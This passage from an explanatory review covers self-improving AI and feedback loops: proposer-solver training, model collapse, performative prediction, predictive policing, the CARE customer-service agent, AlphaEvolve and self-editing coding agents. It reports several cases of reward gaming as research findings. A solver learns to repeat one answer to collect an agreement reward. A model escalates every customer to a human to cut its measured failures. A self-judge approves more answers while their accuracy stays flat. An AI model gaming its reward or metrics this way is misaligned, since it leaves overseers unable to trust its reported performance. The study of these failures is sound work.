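Proposer-solver systems need to check the problems they generate as well as the answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much each check matters by holding the rewards fixed and changing which problems entered the training data. Their solver had to predict the output of short Python programs. A filter, which they call the gate, admitted a program only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on agreement,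 meaning the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy with gate | Accuracy without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% |
| True output | Agreement | 67% | 0.2% |
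| Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 0.7% |
| Claimed output | True output | not tested | 0.6% |

Before this training, the model's accuracy was about 14%. It improved with the gate and collapsed without it under every combination of rewards tested. When agreement was the reward, the solver learned to give the same answer in every attempt, which earned the full reward whether or not the answer was right. The model collapsed even faster when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues think this was because the cleaner programs made agreement easier.

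Rewards based on the true output failed for a different reason. The training data filled up with programs whose output changes from run to run, leaving no right answer to learn. These programs resemble the coin flips in Noam Brown's objection to automatic teachers. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language in which every valid program has exactly one output. There, a solver rewarded for the true output stayed near its starting accuracy without a gate, while one rewarded for agreement still got worse. The gate is therefore essential only where a problem can be ambiguous or the solver's reward doesn't depend on the true output.

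When the gate let through 5% of the bad programs, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test accuracy stayed at 67%. Test accuracy was still 65% when 20% got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did. Even then, a broader average over several kinds of test was slightly above its starting level, so anyone who looked only at that average would have missed the collapse.

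Even with a perfect gate, progress stopped late in training, when fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs still qualified for the training data. These results all come from one fairly small model, with 4 billion parameters, so a stronger proposer might take much longer to run out of useful problems.

### Model collapse

In the simplest kind of self-training, nothing checks the output, and each model learns to imitate samples from the one before. A bell curve is enough to show what goes wrong. Take a curve with centre μ and variance σ², draw n numbers from it, fit a new curve to those numbers, and repeat. If x̄ is the average of the numbers, the variance of the new curve is

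s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The sum can be rewritten using the old centre:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is nσ². The average of n numbers has variance σ²/n, so the last term is σ² on average. The expected variance of the new curve is therefore (nσ² − σ²)/n, or (1 − 1/n)σ². Each generation multiplies the expected variance by the same factor. With n = 100, it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original after 100 generations, or about 37%.

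The median run retains only about 13% of the original variance, less than the average, because a few runs that stay wide pull the average up. The centre also wanders, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The standard correction of dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but the median run still retains only about 36% of the original variance.

In text, the edges of the curve correspond to things people rarely write. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, a sample of 100 sentences has a 90% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on a sample without it can't learn about it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeated training on generated data degrades real generative models too. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) says they showed that variety disappears quickly, starting with the rarest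 parts of the original data.

Developers don't have to throw the real data away. Suppose the n = 100 original numbers stay in a pool, each generation adds another 100, and each new curve fits the whole pool. Each new batch makes up a smaller part of the pool than the last, so the kth fit removes only a fraction 1/(nk²) of the expected variance. These losses add up to about π²/(6n), or 1.6%. The expected variance therefore never falls below 98% of the original, even though only 1% of the pool is real by the hundredth fit.

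Synthetic data can do harm even when real data is kept in the training set. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a larger training set from producing a better model.

### The argument that self-training cannot explode

In January 2026, Zenil used model collapse to argue against an intelligence explosion. He writes the training data of each generation as a mixture:

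P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Here P is the distribution of real data, Qₜ is the distribution of the current model's output, and αₜ is the share of real data. He argues that an AI that improves itself without people must rely more and more on its own output, so αₜ approaches zero. Under his theorems, the model then loses variety and its average output drifts at random, as in the bell-curve example.

Zenil also appeals to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a new model learns about reality only from the old model's output, it can't contain more information about reality than the old model did. Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a detail that the first copy lost. He concludes that self-training leads to an "implosion" of variety.

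The theorems depend on more than a falling share of real data. In the growing pool, the share of real data also approaches zero, but the curve keeps nearly all its variance because the total number of samples keeps increasing. Zenil's result on drift assumes that each generation adds a random error of the same size, but in the growing pool the errors shrink.

The argument also assumes that nothing outside the model selects its output. When a proof checker filters the model's proofs, the next model depends on both the previous model and the rules of logic, so the inequality no longer limits it in the same way. Zenil accepts this for systems like AlphaZero and exempts cases where a "formal, executable environment" contains the truth. That exemption covers the mathematics and programming tasks that most recent self-training relies on.

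For everything else, he argues that an imperfect verifier leads to the same decline, because the model will learn to exploit the verifier's errors. This can happen, but his theorems do not show that it must. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a verifier that was wrong up to 15% of the time produced most of the improvement that a perfect verifier did. That experiment used a fixed set of problems, but their own results with the leaky gate suggest that errors do more harm when the model also writes the problems, because bad problems then influence what the proposer writes next.

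Zenil's argument works well against a model that imitates its own unchecked output. It applies much less to a system that runs experiments, since he writes that what matters is whether a proposed law or design survives a test whose outcome isn't determined by the model's beliefs.

### Where new information comes from

A model can learn from training data it writes itself, because knowing something in principle is different from being able to use it. The number 8,051 determines its factors, so finding them adds no information in the strict sense of information theory. In practice, someone who tries the prime numbers in order needs 23 divisions to find that 8,051 = 83 × 97. A model that does this work can train on the result and the steps that led to it, and may later factor similar numbers faster. AlphaZero likewise became skilled at chess by working out what the rules implied.

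The example also shows that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding the factors took up to 23 divisions, but one multiplication confirms them. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, consider this kind of asymmetry the reason such training works at all, because it lets a weak checker train a strong solver. But they warn that the loop is incomplete, because a stronger solver doesn't automatically become better at checking answers or writing problems. They also expect models to improve most on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

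How much a model can learn from its data also depends on the model. It learns nothing new from problems that are too easy, and problems that are too hard look like noise to it. Liu and colleagues argue that a model's capacity, such as its size or the computation it uses for each answer, must therefore grow with the difficulty of its data. They also think the loop needs outside information.

A verifier provides some outside information, but not much. Turing saw that rewards alone convey little, and a mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit. The 8,000 marks in the invented round above therefore carry at most 8,000 bits, equivalent to 1,000 characters of plain text. The model can learn from them which of its methods work, but it can hardly learn the chemistry of a newly discovered enzyme.

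### New ability or better use of old ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at things they could already do. One test compares the original and trained models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarizes an earlier study that found trained models were often better than the originals with one attempt, but no better, and sometimes worse, with many. In the invented example, the original model would solve about 798 of the 800 problems within its reach if given 256 attempts at each, so training could hardly add to that number.

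Other evidence supports this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that models already backtrack and check their work before this training, which mainly teaches them when to do so. It also reports that starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for the model Qwen3, produces much of the improvement without any training. In *Survive or Collapse*, a model that was never rewarded for a true answer improved from 14% to 67%. Rewarding agreement can't teach a model what a program prints, so much of the ability was probably there beforehand.

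*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a model whose only reward for an answer is the probability it already gives that answer. Suppose the model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and one round of training squares these and rescales them to add up to 100%. They become about 66%, 24% and 11%. This helps if the first answer is right, but if the second is right, training has made the model more likely to give a wrong answer.

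By contrast, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* argues that a model can get past its original limits if training gives it some outside structure for problems it can't yet solve. Easier versions of a hard problem can lead the model to its first correct solutions, which training can then reward. The hints in STaR also helped with problems the model had failed.

The distinction between sharpening existing skills and learning new ones matters less for long tasks. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution about 1% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. Although the model could already do each step, it can now complete tasks it almost always failed before. Its long solutions can also become training data for still longer ones. So even if training only sharpens existing skills, a strong feedback loop is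 still possible.

### Fields without an answer key

No program can check whether an essay is insightful or a political strategy is wise. *SARL* (2026) describes this as a bottleneck of verifiability. Developers can sometimes get around it by using a reference answer that a person wrote. Liu and colleagues describe methods that reward a model for reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable. These methods need no separate checker, but someone still has to supply the reference answers.

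Asking the model to check its own work is less dependable. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jie Huang and colleagues, which found that language models can't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and often do worse after revising it. Having two copies of a model talk to each other doesn't necessarily help either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that long conversations between language models tend to drift towards the same few patterns regardless of the topic.

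*G-Zero* (2026) tried to do without a verifier by rewarding a proposer for hints that strongly affected another model's answers. After two successful rounds, a trial third round on one model failed because the model's answers had become so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs of training examples. The researchers think the useful hints had run out and the proposer had begun producing odd ones that changed the answers without improving them.

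*J-Zero* trains the judge along with the proposer and the solver. The judge practises on pairs of answers, some better than the solver can write in one go, so that its standards can rise as the solver improves. The system improved for ten rounds and gained 11.23 points on tasks without an automatic check, slightly more than the 9.47 points it gained on checkable ones. This is the best evidence so far that the loop can work without automatic checks. But the judge could still be getting worse too slowly for ten rounds to show it. Bailey and colleagues say they noticed their own proposer getting worse only because they trained for much longer than earlier researchers had.

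## What happens when a system learns from the results of its own past actions?

Many systems learn from data that their own past actions influenced. For example, a bank's model helps decide who gets a loan, and the bank later trains a new model on who repaid. The repayment records can provide new information, such as that certain borrowers are safer than the old model predicted. But they can also merely reflect the old model's choices. The bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so the records don't show which rejections were mistakes.

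### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. Officers record the crimes they come across, so a district with more patrols produces more records even if it has no more crime. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model of this loop, in which an urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with the district, A or B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district on the label. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball with that label.

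Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B. If patrols are sent to each area in proportion to the crimes already recorded there, B's share of patrols approaches 100%, although it would be only 52.4% if patrols matched actual crime. When half the recorded crimes are in B, about 52.4% of the new ones will be in B. Once B has 52.4% of the recorded crimes, it gets 54.8% of the new ones, and its share keeps growing.

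This result describes the very long run. Starting from equal numbers, and ignoring chance, A's records would have to grow about 3.5 billion-fold before B received 90% of the patrols. A system that discards old records shifts much faster because new records have less history to outweigh. In a simulation based on data from Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues removed 1% of the balls at random each day. The busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days it ended up with practically all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

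The forecasts would look accurate throughout. Once every patrol goes to B, officers discover crime only in B, just as the system predicted. To tell whether the system has learned anything about crime, someone has to test it on data it did not select, for example by sending some patrols to randomly chosen districts.

The published correction discards more records from the places that get more patrols. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, the system keeps 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B. The expected number of records it keeps is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times the crime rate in A, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the crime rate in B, so the records reflect crime again. Ensign and colleagues tested this correction on PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. The uncorrected forecasts varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the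 right shares.

However, the correction assumes that a patrol is equally good at discovering crime in either district. If officers search people more often in one district, its recorded crime will be too high even with equal patrols, and the correction may fail.

### Recommendations and clicks

The urn also describes a simple recommender system. Suppose a video site offers cooking and travel videos, viewers click on 10% of either kind, and the site recommends each kind in proportion to its past clicks. If the site starts with one click on each, cooking's long-run share of the recommendations is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Half the time, one kind ends up with more than three quarters of the recommendations, even though viewers like both equally. The site could avoid this by dividing each kind's clicks by the number of times it showed that kind, as long as it kept showing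 both.

A recommendation system can change its audience as well as the data it records. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of news recommendations that shift readers' political opinions. They also describe voice assistants that work poorly for non-native speakers. Some of these speakers stop using the product, so the next version has even less of their speech to learn from. But Pagan and colleagues find that some feedback loops reduce biases.

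Competition between services adds another loop. For example, a restaurant site with better suggestions attracts more users, whose reviews improve its suggestions. Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2021), in *Competing AI*, simulated this with prediction programs that received data only from the users who chose them. In one experiment, four programs learned to recognise five hand gestures. When users chose at random, all four did about equally well on every gesture. When users were about 3,000 times as likely to choose a program that was right as one that was wrong, each program became good at one or two gestures and poor at the rest.

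The programs therefore improved for the users they already had and got worse for the population as a whole. Users still benefited from having a choice, up to a point. In one set of runs on the gesture data, they received the most accurate predictions when 16 programs competed. With more, each had too little data to learn from.

### When repeated retraining settles down

A prediction that influences what it predicts is called performative. Suppose 5% of a bank's borrowers would default at its normal interest rate. The bank charges more when it forecasts more defaults, and the higher rate causes further defaults. Say the actual default rate is 5% plus half the forecast. A forecast of 5% then leads to a default rate of 7.5%. The model retrained on that result forecasts 7.5%, which leads to 8.75%. The forecasts approach 10%, a stable point where the forecast matches the result and retraining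 no longer changes the model. If the bank reacted more strongly, so that the default rate was 5% plus 1.2 times the forecast, the forecasts would go from 5% to 11%, 18.2% and 26.8%, and keep rising until everyone defaulted.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved that repeated retraining settles to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. It limits how far the data can shift when the model's adjustable numbers change by one unit.
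- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. It says how sharply, at the least, the loss curves upwards away from its lowest point. If the loss is shaped like a shallow bowl, a small shift in the data can move the lowest point a long way.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model's numbers change by one unit.

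Each round shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. This ratio acts as a loop gain, and the theorem applies only when it is below one. In the bank example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every round, from 5 percentage points to 2.5 and then 1.25.

The bound can't simply be relaxed, because Perdomo and colleagues constructed cases where retraining never settles when just one of the conditions fails. But it is narrow, since the loss of a large neural network is not shaped like a single bowl, and the data may also respond abruptly to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools, which often provide extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In the extreme case, all students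 who get help graduate and all others drop out. If a model predicts that every student will drop out, they all get help and graduate. Retrained on those results, the model predicts that everyone will graduate, so the help stops, the students drop out, and the forecasts keep alternating forever.

Later work relaxes the condition. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers the case where only part of the data responds to the model. If at least half of the data in every round does not, retraining can tolerate twice the sensitivity. Farina and Perdomo avoid limits on sensitivity by choosing at random among the models from successive rounds. This works if the training method does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done on the same data. In the school example, training on all past data rather than only the latest round would produce forecasts that hover around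 the cutoff instead of swinging between extremes.

A stable model can still be bad. At the bank's stable point, the forecast itself causes half of the defaults. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example that meets the bound of Perdomo and colleagues, but in which retraining settles on the model that does worst of all when each is tested on the data its own use would produce.

### How human data limits the growth of bias

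The internet text and pictures used to train models increasingly include the output of earlier models. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) examines when this makes a bias grow. Suppose a set of photographs shows female health workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most probable label will label every new picture "nurse". If as many newly labelled pictures are added as the set already contains, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. A model that picks labels at random in the original proportions would mislabel individual pictures more often, but the share would stay at 67%.

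Say that people label m new examples in each round and the model labels k. Let δ be the largest average difference between the bias in the model's output and the bias in its training data. As long as δ doesn't grow as the data set does, the total bias added never exceeds

δ(m + k)/m

The limit is 5δ if the model labels 80% of the new examples and 2δ if it labels half. These are the totals for loop gains of 0.8 and 0.5, because the model's share of the new data determines how much of the bias carries over. Without human labels, m is zero and the formula gives no limit.

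In an experiment with pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs, δ was small. After many rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, it predicted "dog" only 0.8 percentage points too often. Its accuracy rose by 1.6 points because the data set had grown. The loop therefore increased both accuracy and bias, but measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the increase in bias.

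In another experiment, on activities such as cooking, 70% of the people in the original data were labelled female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Under the formula, the bias could then rise to 100%, and after 16 rounds it had reached 97%. When people supplied half the new labels, it still reached 95%. The formula also assumes that the human share of new data stays constant, which Taori and Hashimoto acknowledge may not hold as people use AI more.

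### Agents that learn from their own work

The same kind of loop could help systems learn things that no person has written down. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience". They expected agents, which are systems that take actions to carry out tasks, to learn mainly by interacting with the world over long periods. The agents' rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's heart rate for a fitness assistant, rather than from a person's opinion of the advice.

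A customer-service agent at the Chinese delivery company Meituan shows what this can look like in practice. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a smaller model of their own, with 31 billion parameters. They first trained it on past conversations. The model then served some of the customers and learned from its failures:

1. A separate, more capable AI model inspects the conversations for failures and works out whether the model, its instructions or its tools were at fault. Engineers fix the tools and instructions.
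2. If the model was at fault, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and proposes a better one, which goes through a separate check.
3. A copy of the agent's model sees this diagnosis and acts as the teacher. The agent itself faces the same decision without the diagnosis, and training brings its answer closer to the teacher's.
4. The new version takes a fixed test of 559 simulated cases. It must score at least as well as the current version, do well enough in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and receive a person's approval.

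The simulator checks what the agent did as well as what it told the customer. A refund counts only if the agent issued it.

| Version | Failure rate found by inspection | Simulated cases passed | Customer satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 6.42% | 93.0% | −4.6 points |
| Round 1 | 4.35% | 93.1% | −8.0 points |
| Round 2 | 4.72% | 94.6% | −4.9 points |
| Round 3 | 4.47% | 95.3% | −3.1 points |
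| Round 4 | 4.11% | 95.2% | +0.3 points |
| Round 5 | 1.97% | 94.1% | +1.7 points |

GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 4.60% and passed 96.8% of the cases. The small model caught up with it overall, although the final lead in satisfaction could easily be due to chance. The gains did not accelerate. The combined test score rose by 1.1 points in the first round and by about 0.1 to 0.5 points in each later one, though it started above 93 out of 100. Part of the improvement also came from a stronger model, which found the failures and wrote the repairs. Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept these steps separate, because a model that diagnosed its own failures might reinforce its errors.

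One of their experiments shows why the agent needed more than one test. They trained the model from round 4 on the same repairs, using a different method that taught it to prefer the repaired reply to the original. Its failure rate fell to 1.88%, slightly lower than the deployed version's. But it had learned to hand customers to a human straight away, which left it few decisions to get wrong, and it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

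### Why real experience arrives slowly

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Meituan's agent took 67 days (30 July to 5 October 2026) to go from its first deployed version to its fifth update, and in the last round it learned from only 280 repaired decisions.

One reason is that a program can't make real-world results arrive sooner. A bank has to wait years to find out whether a customer repays a five-year loan, and a school has to wait for its students to graduate. Running more copies of an agent produces more experience per day, but it doesn't shorten these waits.

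Real results are also harder to interpret than that of a chess game. According to Jiang and colleagues, most customers never rate their conversation, and those who do may be reacting to a late courier or bad food, so they decided against using satisfaction as a reward. Mistakes also affect real people, so a company can't let its agent try out bad refunds the way AlphaZero tried out bad moves. The company's policies change as well, so a decision that was right last month may now be wrong.

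An agent that learns from its failures has fewer of them to learn from as it improves. At a failure rate of 6.42%, about one conversation in 16 contains a failure, but at 1.97% only about one in 51 does. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent improves along with the player.

A simulator can avoid some of these delays. In Meituan's simulated cases, a virtual clock can skip the wait for a refund review. But Jiang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones, which requires real conversations.

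## How does AI take part in building better AI?

Neither AlphaZero nor Meituan's customer-service agent changed how it learned, but a loop in AI research has to change the methods, code or tools behind later learning. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes checking whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement.

Machines can already discover learning methods. In reinforcement learning, a program's adjustable numbers change in response to rewards, following an update rule that people usually write. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, replaced this rule with a neural network called the meta-network. Many programs learned to play Atari games using the meta-network as their update rule. The computer then estimated how a small change in the meta-network would have affected their learning, adjusted the meta-network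 to improve that learning, and repeated the process. The resulting rule beat human-designed rules on these games and on several others not used in its training. More computing power and a wider range of training environments improved it further.

One loop therefore learned to play the games, while a slower loop around it learned the rule that the first loop used to learn. But people had written the procedure for the slower loop, and the improved game-playing agents couldn't help with it, because skill at Atari doesn't help design a meta-network. People had also decided what kind of rule the meta-network could express, so the search could never find a completely different way of learning.

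### What AI does at each stage

Language models can take part in much more of the work, because they can read papers, write programs and run experiments. How much they do varies by stage. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and web search, rates how independently AI worked on 11 of the development team's tasks. AI ran experiments and handled deployment on its own, working towards goals that people had set. In designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm, it only carried out procedures that people had specified. The other seven tasks fell in between. These ratings are one team's opinions of its own work, but other evidence supports them.

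AI helps find ideas mostly by trying out variations. ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, searches for better training data, model designs and learning algorithms. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, it found a new design for the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to each other. The new design raised a benchmark score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. However, Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said people always propose the core ideas and the initial purpose of the experiments.

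AI now writes most of the code at some companies. Der Spiegel (2026) puts the share at more than 80% at Anthropic, but adds that developers must check the code line by line because too often it doesn't work. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes. Agents also launch and monitor experiments and fix the ones that crash, while people decide which questions are worth the computing power.

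Models write exercises and solutions for training data and practice environments, as in the proposer-solver systems. People still choose the skills to practise and, in most cases, decide what counts as success.

AI also helps with post-training, which turns a model that has learned from text into a useful assistant or problem solver. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller one, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI didn't mention this in the 81-page document it published about the model.

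PostTrainBench provides better public evidence. It gives an agent a fixed amount of time to post-train a small model that has not yet been trained for use. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports results for four such models on a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Together, the untreated models solved the equivalent of 2 problems out of 120, those post-trained by an agent running on GPT-5.4 solved 4, and the versions post-trained by the models' own makers solved 35. The comparison is uneven because the makers didn't have to keep to the benchmark's time limit. Agents have done much better at teaching models to write code. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent post-trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to score close to the 68.9% that its official version scores on a programming test.

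Developers use AI models as judges in evaluations, but a judge can share the faults of the model it judges. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) mentions a self-play experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their true accuracy stayed the same. People still decide what the tests should measure and whether to release the model.

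### From a 1% saving to a 52-fold speed-up

AI also helps improve the chips and data centres that models run on. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025. It starts with a working program and a way of scoring it. Google's Gemini language models suggest changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. The method therefore works only on problems where a computer can score the solutions.

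DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which freed an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming AI chip and made one piece of the code for training Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The chip and training improvements create a feedback loop, because Gemini is the model that suggests AlphaEvolve's changes.

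The feedback was weak, though. A 1% saving shortens a 100-day training run by only one day. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so to save only 1% overall, that code must have accounted for only about 5% of the total training time. Training Gemini slightly faster also doesn't necessarily make it any better at finding the next saving.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports much larger gains on a test in which a model is given a program that trains a small language model and has to make the program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A one-hour training run would take about 20 minutes with the first speed-up and just over a minute with the second. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

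This is strong evidence that models became much better at optimising code within a year, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could train its own models 52 times faster. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, and engineers have already worked hard on the code for the largest models. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a better indication of how much could still be saved in such code in 2025, though a better optimiser might find more.

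### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that gives the model its instructions and tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the language model fixed and lets the agent edit its own harness. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive. As *Dalek* (2026) explains, it favours agents by their performance and takes account of how many descendants they already have.
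2. The chosen agent changes its own code, for instance by adding a better tool for editing files.
3. The new agent tries a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works, it joins the archive, even if it isn't the best so far, because a weaker agent may turn out to have better descendants.

The best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

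This is closer to recursive self-improvement than Oh's meta-network, because editing an agent's code is a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at producing its successor. However, the agents couldn't change the archive or the rule for choosing from it. A later system, Hyperagents, combines the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program that can rewrite both.

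A system can reach a high final score without becoming better at improving itself. Similarly, if someone rolls a die repeatedly and records the highest number so far, the record can rise even though the rolling never gets better. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a swap test, in which researchers give the improvers from the beginning and end of the process the same starting system and the same budget, then compare what they produce. If the later improver produces better successors, the system has become better at making improvements.

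Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, 26 of which claimed to have produced a better improver, meaning a system that is better at making improvements. Of these 26, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget. Of the 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, only 22% repeated the experiment by running the loop at least two more times and testing the results.

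The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an AI coding agent wrote programs for a simulated robot. In all eight comparisons, an agent that repaired its previous program did better than one that started afresh. When the agent that started afresh could make as many attempts and keep the best, the repairing agent won only five comparisons and lost three. *Dalek* cites a similar result, in which agents that evolve their own harnesses did not consistently beat simply letting a model spend more computation on each task when budgets were equal.

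### A training run without people in the loop

The largest public experiment of this kind comes from Amazon. Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, automated the post-training of Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, in a version with 30 billion parameters. They entered it in a competition in which everyone starts with the same model and tries to make it better at logic puzzles. In each round:

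1. Eight identical agents receive the same working training code. One leaves the method unchanged, which shows how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each try a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data.
2. The agents start the training runs, fix whatever breaks, and report their results.
3. Another agent summarises the reports and looks up the scores on the competition's public leaderboard.
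4. A "meta agent" writes the plan for the next round, following rules that it can't change.

After four rounds over several weeks, the model scored 0.86, which put it 8th among roughly 4,000 entries. The top human entry scored 0.87. Nobody intervened between the initial set-up and the final submission.

Shi and colleagues are most interested in how the system responded when its own internal test became misleading. In later rounds, some changes raised the internal test score to 0.93 or 0.94 and the score on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score stayed at 0.84 to 0.85. The meta agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and looked for changes that would raise the leaderboard score, even if they lowered the internal one.

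Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, and it is more than a blind search for a higher score. But they had already given the meta agent fixed rules to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between them. They had also supplied working training code, and each round started again from it. Only the plan and a record of what the agents had learned carried over between rounds.

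The system used the leaderboard to decide what to try next, so its final score of 0.86 isn't an independent measure of how good the model became. The ranking is still a reasonable comparison, because the human competitors could see the leaderboard too. The process was not fully self-reinforcing, because the finished model solved logic puzzles and did not take over training the next one.

### Research without a score to raise

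All these agents had a numerical score to improve, but much of AI research consists of choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it, and noticing when an approach has failed. Blind peer review is one way to test whether AI can do such work, and a paper by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold of a conference workshop in 2025. But reviewers are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which suggest that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if other reviewers had judged them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

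Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for running experiments, and internet access. The original papers' authors then graded the agent's two papers as if they were conference submissions, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

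The two agents completed all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the human authors' ideas. They then tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and treated the negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. They finished with time to spare and more than half the money for the model unspent.

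The agents received useful criticism but couldn't turn it into a better plan. They asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times and never received an acceptance. Those reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing better experiments.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so a single model or its tools probably did not cause them. Both models now have stronger successors, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test them.

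### Five levels and two kinds of recursion

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by Duan and colleagues from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, arranges self-improvement in five levels. From the accounts by Bai and colleagues and in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, they are roughly as follows:

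1. The AI carries out improvement procedures that people designed.
2. It chooses how to improve itself.
3. It decides what new information or experience it needs, and obtains it.
4. It keeps adapting to changes after deployment.
5. It improves the methods by which it improves.

At every level, the improvement has to last beyond a single task and pass to the system's successors, so correcting one answer in a conversation doesn't count.

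A rough placement of the cases looks like this:

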